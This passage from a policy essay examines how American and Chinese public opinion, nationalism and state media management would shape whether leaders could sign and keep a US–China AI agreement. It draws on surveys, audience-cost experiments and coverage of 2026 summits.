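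The other interpretation is that the public would accept only an agreement that preserves the American lead. The 69% in the Third Way poll chose cooperation over "trying to stop China at every turn", an alternative so extreme that many people who want the United States to stay ahead would reject it. Sagatelova and Guha themselves conclude that voters support cooperation only if the United States prevails on its core interests. In the autumn survey, Republicans were uncomfortable even with China equalling American power.

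The administration's account of its policy fits this second interpretation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, AsiaOne reports. In the same interview, he said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead and that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

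The lack of punishment from voters in 2026 does not show whether opinion constrained Trump, because he made no agreement for them to react to. He may have avoided limits on American AI because he expected a backlash, in which case opinion constrained him even though no election result would show it. Or he may not have wanted limits. He has often said that he opposes strict regulation of AI, so he might have made the same choices even if the whole public had favoured limits.

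American leaders would find it much harder to win support for an agreement that slowed AI development in the United States as well as in China. Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, but they are more divided when pollsters ask whether they would risk falling behind China. Opponents in Congress would focus on that risk, and members who support tighter chip controls could argue that the agreement gave up the lead those controls were meant to protect. Verified limits on both countries would be the best answer to that argument, since they could slow American companies without letting China catch up.

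## How opinion limits Chinese leaders

Chinese leaders are freer than American ones to sign an AI agreement because they face no competitive election and control much of what the public hears. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but in practice it approves what the Communist Party's leaders have already decided. The range of agreements China could ratify therefore depends mainly on those leaders. Public anger could still narrow that range, especially if an agreement looked like giving in to the United States.

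### How an unelected leader could pay a price

Protest is the most obvious danger. In *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, Kelley (2019) reports political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's view that Chinese leaders are extremely afraid of criticism that could grow into a movement against Party rule, and find it hard to predict which criticism will. Patriotic protests are especially hard to handle. The Party teaches people to defend the nation, so it looks weak if the police break up a crowd demanding a tougher line on Japan. But if the crowd stays, it may start complaining about corruption or unemployment.

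Public anger could also help a leader's rivals inside the Party, who could use it as proof that he had mishandled a foreign government. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats, too, can face audience costs. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, set out her three conditions:

- people at home have some way to punish the leader
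- they think badly of backing down
- foreigners can see that both of these are true

Weeks found that countries were about as likely to respond with military action to threats from single-party states as to threats from democracies. If the threatened countries had thought single-party leaders could bluff without consequences, they should have resisted those leaders' threats more often.

Weeks's theory may fit China less well under Xi than under his predecessors. She expected weaker audience costs under a personal dictator, because the people who could remove him depend on him for their careers. Xi has abolished the presidential term limit and purged many senior officials and generals, so a rival would struggle to use public anger against him. Outsiders know too little about the Party's top ranks to be sure.

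The Party's claim to have ended a century of humiliation by foreign powers adds to the pressure, because a humiliating agreement would weaken one of its main arguments for staying in power. Many people seem to share this concern for national dignity, judging by the reasons respondents in Tsinghua's 2025 survey gave for retaliating against American tariffs.

### How the Party manages public anger

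Party officials call their approach "public opinion channelling", a term that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, introduced in 2008. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares the system to a dam with hundreds of gates. Officials can use threatening editorials, popular commentators and looser censorship to direct anger towards a foreign dispute, or they can hold that anger back when they want calm.

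Chinese leaders publicized one dispute with India and played down another. In 2017, Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project for 72 days. Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and state media warned that the public's patience was running short. In 2020, dozens of soldiers died in clashes on the border. Beijing tried to limit what the Chinese public knew, and did not announce any Chinese deaths until the following February. The deadlier crisis got less publicity, so publicity evidently depended more on official decisions than on the seriousness of the event.

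Beijing sometimes uses a hostile media campaign to calm the public rather than to prepare for a confrontation. University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018) describes research by Frances Wang on 19 diplomatic crises over Chinese territorial disputes. When an international tribunal ruled on the Philippines' South China Sea case in 2016, Beijing used a media campaign to calm an angry public and prepare it for a moderate policy. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* (Chubb and Wang, 2023) discusses four possible purposes of such campaigns: to mobilise people, threaten a foreign government, divert attention or pacify the public. One campaign can serve several purposes. An American official who read an angry Chinese editorial about an AI agreement could not tell from it whether Beijing was about to reject the agreement or sign it.

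### Whether nationalism ties Beijing's hands

Chinese diplomats often tell foreign governments that public opinion prevents a compromise. Some scholars largely believe them, arguing that years of patriotic education have produced a public that will not forgive weakness, and that leaders have to follow public opinion. Others think the leadership can raise or calm nationalism as needed, which would make the diplomats' claim mostly a bargaining tactic.

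Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, combines the two positions. Protests are risky for the government and damaging to repress, so by allowing them it shows foreigners that it is prepared to stand firm. Stopping them early suggests that it wants room to compromise. The authorities allowed protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. On this theory, leaders can manage opinion most easily before crowds gather, and have less choice afterwards.

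Pointing to an angry public helps a negotiator only if the other side believes the claim and gives way. The Asia Society tested this in 2022 with an experiment in 11 Asian and Pacific countries. Respondents read about a secret crisis between their country and China, then learned that Beijing had made it public. More than a third changed their minds about how their own government should respond, and more of them moved towards confrontation than away from it. Many also thought China had become less likely to use force. No Americans took part, but the results suggest that Beijing would gain little by stirring up anger during talks on AI.

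The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has questioned whether nationalism in China was rising at all. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* describes his analysis of a long-running survey of Beijing residents, which asked how far they agreed with three statements:

- they would rather be a citizen of China than of any other country
- China is better than most other countries
- everyone should support their government even when it is wrong

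Between 2002 and 2015, strong agreement fell sharply for the first and last statements and rose slightly for the second. Young people were less nationalistic than their elders throughout. In 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, more than 70% of young respondents preferred Chinese citizenship to any other, up from about half in 2007, but the surge did not last. China's foreign policy became tougher over the same period, so rising popular nationalism poorly explains the change.

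Johnston's data cover only Beijing, although a national survey in 2008 gave similar results. The data also end before the trade war and the chip controls. Leaders could still feel constrained by nationalism that is high but not rising.

People can want a tough foreign policy without being especially nationalistic. In a 2019 study, Weiss examined five surveys from 1998 to 2016, which included nearly 2,600 urban adults, 358 members of the elite and 5,445 internet users. Majorities wanted higher defence spending and greater reliance on the military, and were willing to send troops to recover disputed islands. Internet users and elites were more hawkish than other people, and the young may have been more hawkish than the old. Some of this support was shallow. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20% if the question made clear that it meant fighting.

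More recent surveys also suggest that many people would accept a compromise in return for concessions. China Pulse asked 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026 whether China should back down from its claim to Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims. If Manila reduced its military cooperation with the United States and removed missiles that could reach Beijing, 43% agreed and 39% disagreed. Fewer agreed if Manila instead supported Beijing's position on Taiwan, with 38% in favor and 45% opposed.

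Opinion on Taiwan itself is more hawkish. In the same survey, 47% disagreed that unification should never involve force and 38% agreed, according to The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*.

Hawkish views may also be calmer than they look online. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* defines hawkishness towards the United States as pessimism about cooperation, and reports that survey respondents were less emotional than posts on the Chinese internet suggest. A modest first agreement that worked might persuade a pessimist, but perhaps not someone who felt insulted by the United States.

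### Experiments on backing down

Li and Chen tested directly whether Chinese people punish their government for backing down. In 2014 they repeated Michael Tomz's American experiment in China, with 3,261 adults from an online panel. Some read that China stayed out when one country invaded another. Others read that China threatened or used force against the invader and then backed down. The table shows how much higher disapproval was among people who read that their country backed down than among those who read that it stayed out.

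| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 points | 32 points |

Backing down was unpopular in both countries, but further escalation increased that disapproval much more in the United States. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gave its government credit for a show of strength. But each Chinese figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences between them may not be real, and Li and Chen may be reading too much into them.

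After a verbal threat, most of the extra disapproval of the Chinese government also came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. In the United States, most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have approved.

Backing down raised disapproval by 6 points among Party members and 11 points among non-members. Li and Chen take this as a sign that the public is a bigger threat to leaders than Party members are. But the sample contained fewer than 900 Party members, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Few of those members, if any, would have been senior enough to challenge a leader.

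A later experiment more closely resembles an AI agreement because it involved a promise instead of a threat. In May 2015, Li and Chen asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. About 16% disapproved when China stayed out, compared with 25% when it promised to take part and then sent no one or withdrew early. Of those who disapproved and gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation.

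It is less clear what disapproving citizens would do. In the first round of the 2014 study, 52% of them said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% would write their own and 24% would do nothing. Censors could delete these posts. Li and Chen cite 2013 research showing that Chinese censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders but not posts that could start a protest, and online controls have tightened since then.

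How a leader talks affects how much the public disapproves of compromise. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster (vague threats that came to nothing). Approval also rose when respondents read that restraint now would bring success later, or when they were reminded of past injustices by foreign powers. A Chinese leader can therefore sound tough in public and still compromise, as long as he avoids specific threats.

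Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked for justifications that would make a concession acceptable. Their 2015 survey experiment described a hypothetical conflict with Japan and varied what Chinese leaders did or said as they backed down. Four approaches seemed to reduce public pressure to fight:

- threatening economic sanctions in place of force
- describing China as a peaceful nation
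- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- pointing out what a conflict would cost China's economy

American military threats could backfire by making the Chinese public more hostile and a concession harder for Chinese leaders. A threat to tighten chip controls unless Beijing signed an AI agreement might do the same, although the experiment tested only military threats.

China's behaviour in real disputes largely matches what these experiments predict. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023), which studies three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere, argues that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major clash. Its leaders may back down simply because they fear war, but the Chinese public has evidently not stopped them.

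### How state media present deals with Washington

Chinese state media usually present deals with the United States as a sign of China's strength. In late April 2025, when tariffs were above 100%, the foreign ministry said in a video that China would not kneel. Two weeks later, the two governments each cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster credited China's firm countermeasures. The equal cuts made the truce easy to present as an American retreat. The telephone poll under way at the time found no sign of a backlash, and support for cooperation with Washington rose.

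Coverage of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 stressed how well his hosts treated him. The People's Daily gave its whole front page to the trip, with six photographs, according to ABC News' *In China, the Xi-Trump summit is seen as projecting image* (2026). A student in Beijing told the Associated Press that the reception showed how powerful China had become. This student had clearly absorbed the official message, but a few interviews cannot show what the public thought.

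After the Shenzhen summit in November, state media focused on Xi's role as host of the first joint meeting of the Chinese, American and Russian leaders. A People's Daily article described Trump and Vladimir Putin walking out at almost the same time to greet him, according to The Straits Times' *China paints Xi as maker of historic talks with Trump, Putin* (2026). *How Russia and Chinese state media reported summit* (Matthews, 2026) noted that the Global Times highlighted Xi's four points on how major countries should get along.

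Beijing's official summary of the Shenzhen talks did not mention the trade truce, rare earths, chip controls or Chinese promises to buy American farm goods, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Leaders can make or delay a concession more easily if most of the public never hears about it. China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. A former Chinese foreign ministry official told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step. Analysts explained this as a way to keep leverage over Washington, a motive that has little to do with public opinion.

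China's official message on AI is that it and the United States should cooperate as equals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's statement that the September trade talks, which included AI, followed the principle of mutual respect. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) called AI cooperation imperative, but also accused "certain forces in Washington" of exaggerating a Chinese threat to justify chip controls. China Daily's *Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (2026) defended the new AI dialogue but criticised American limits on investment.

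Those three articles are in English, so they may show what Beijing wants foreigners to read. But a Chinese-language commentary from China Economic Net, a state news site, made much the same argument on 1 October. It called the two countries the most influential AI economies, with complementary strengths, and urged both to give up zero-sum thinking.

Beijing also passed up a chance to stoke anger about American military AI. On 18 September, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring because an AI-generated report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear components bound for Iran. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident, according to *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Trade negotiators met in New York two days later and discussed AI. Chinese readers could still learn about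 the ship from Huxiu, so censors had not completely suppressed the story.

### Whether an AI agreement would provoke the same feelings

Most of the experiments concern military crises or disputed territory, but an AI agreement would not require China to give up land. People in China also seem less worried about uncontrolled AI than about many other dangers, so few are likely to follow the details closely. A dialogue or a channel for reporting accidents would give them little to be angry about. More of them worry about a technological blockade, so an agreement that openly accepted American chip controls would be more sensitive.

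A pledge to accept American leadership in AI would probably be the hardest term to defend. Few respondents in the 2025 telephone poll wanted China to have no leadership role in the world. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* reports that 97% considered their country's position in the world at least somewhat strong, and 95% expected it to become stronger within five years. None of these questions mentioned AI, but people who expect their country to keep rising have little reason to accept second place in an important technology.

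An agreement could leave the United States ahead without stating it, for example by setting the same limit on both countries' future models. Chinese state media could call that equal treatment. But to build support for the agreement, an American president would want to assure Congress that the lead was safe. People in China might hear about that assurance, which could damage the agreement in Beijing.

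Inspections could raise a different grievance. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search of the ship in a Saudi port. The search found none, and Washington refused to apologise. Chinese commentators still cite the incident as a humiliation. Yet China has accepted routine international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member.

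Beijing would therefore find inspections easier to defend if an international body carried them out in both countries. Quek and Johnston's result on United Nations mediation supports this, though it concerned a military crisis. Equal treatment is already an issue for the AI incident channel. Huxiu reports that the two governments have not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want Washington to decide alone.

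Chinese public opinion would do little to make Beijing keep an AI agreement. The peacekeeping experiment suggests that people would disapprove of a broken promise, but its participants all knew the government had broken one. State media would not report a secret training run that exceeded the agreed limits. If the United States exposed it, Beijing could deny the accusation, and many people in China would believe their own government over Washington. American negotiators would have to rely on inspections or US intelligence to find out whether China was complying.
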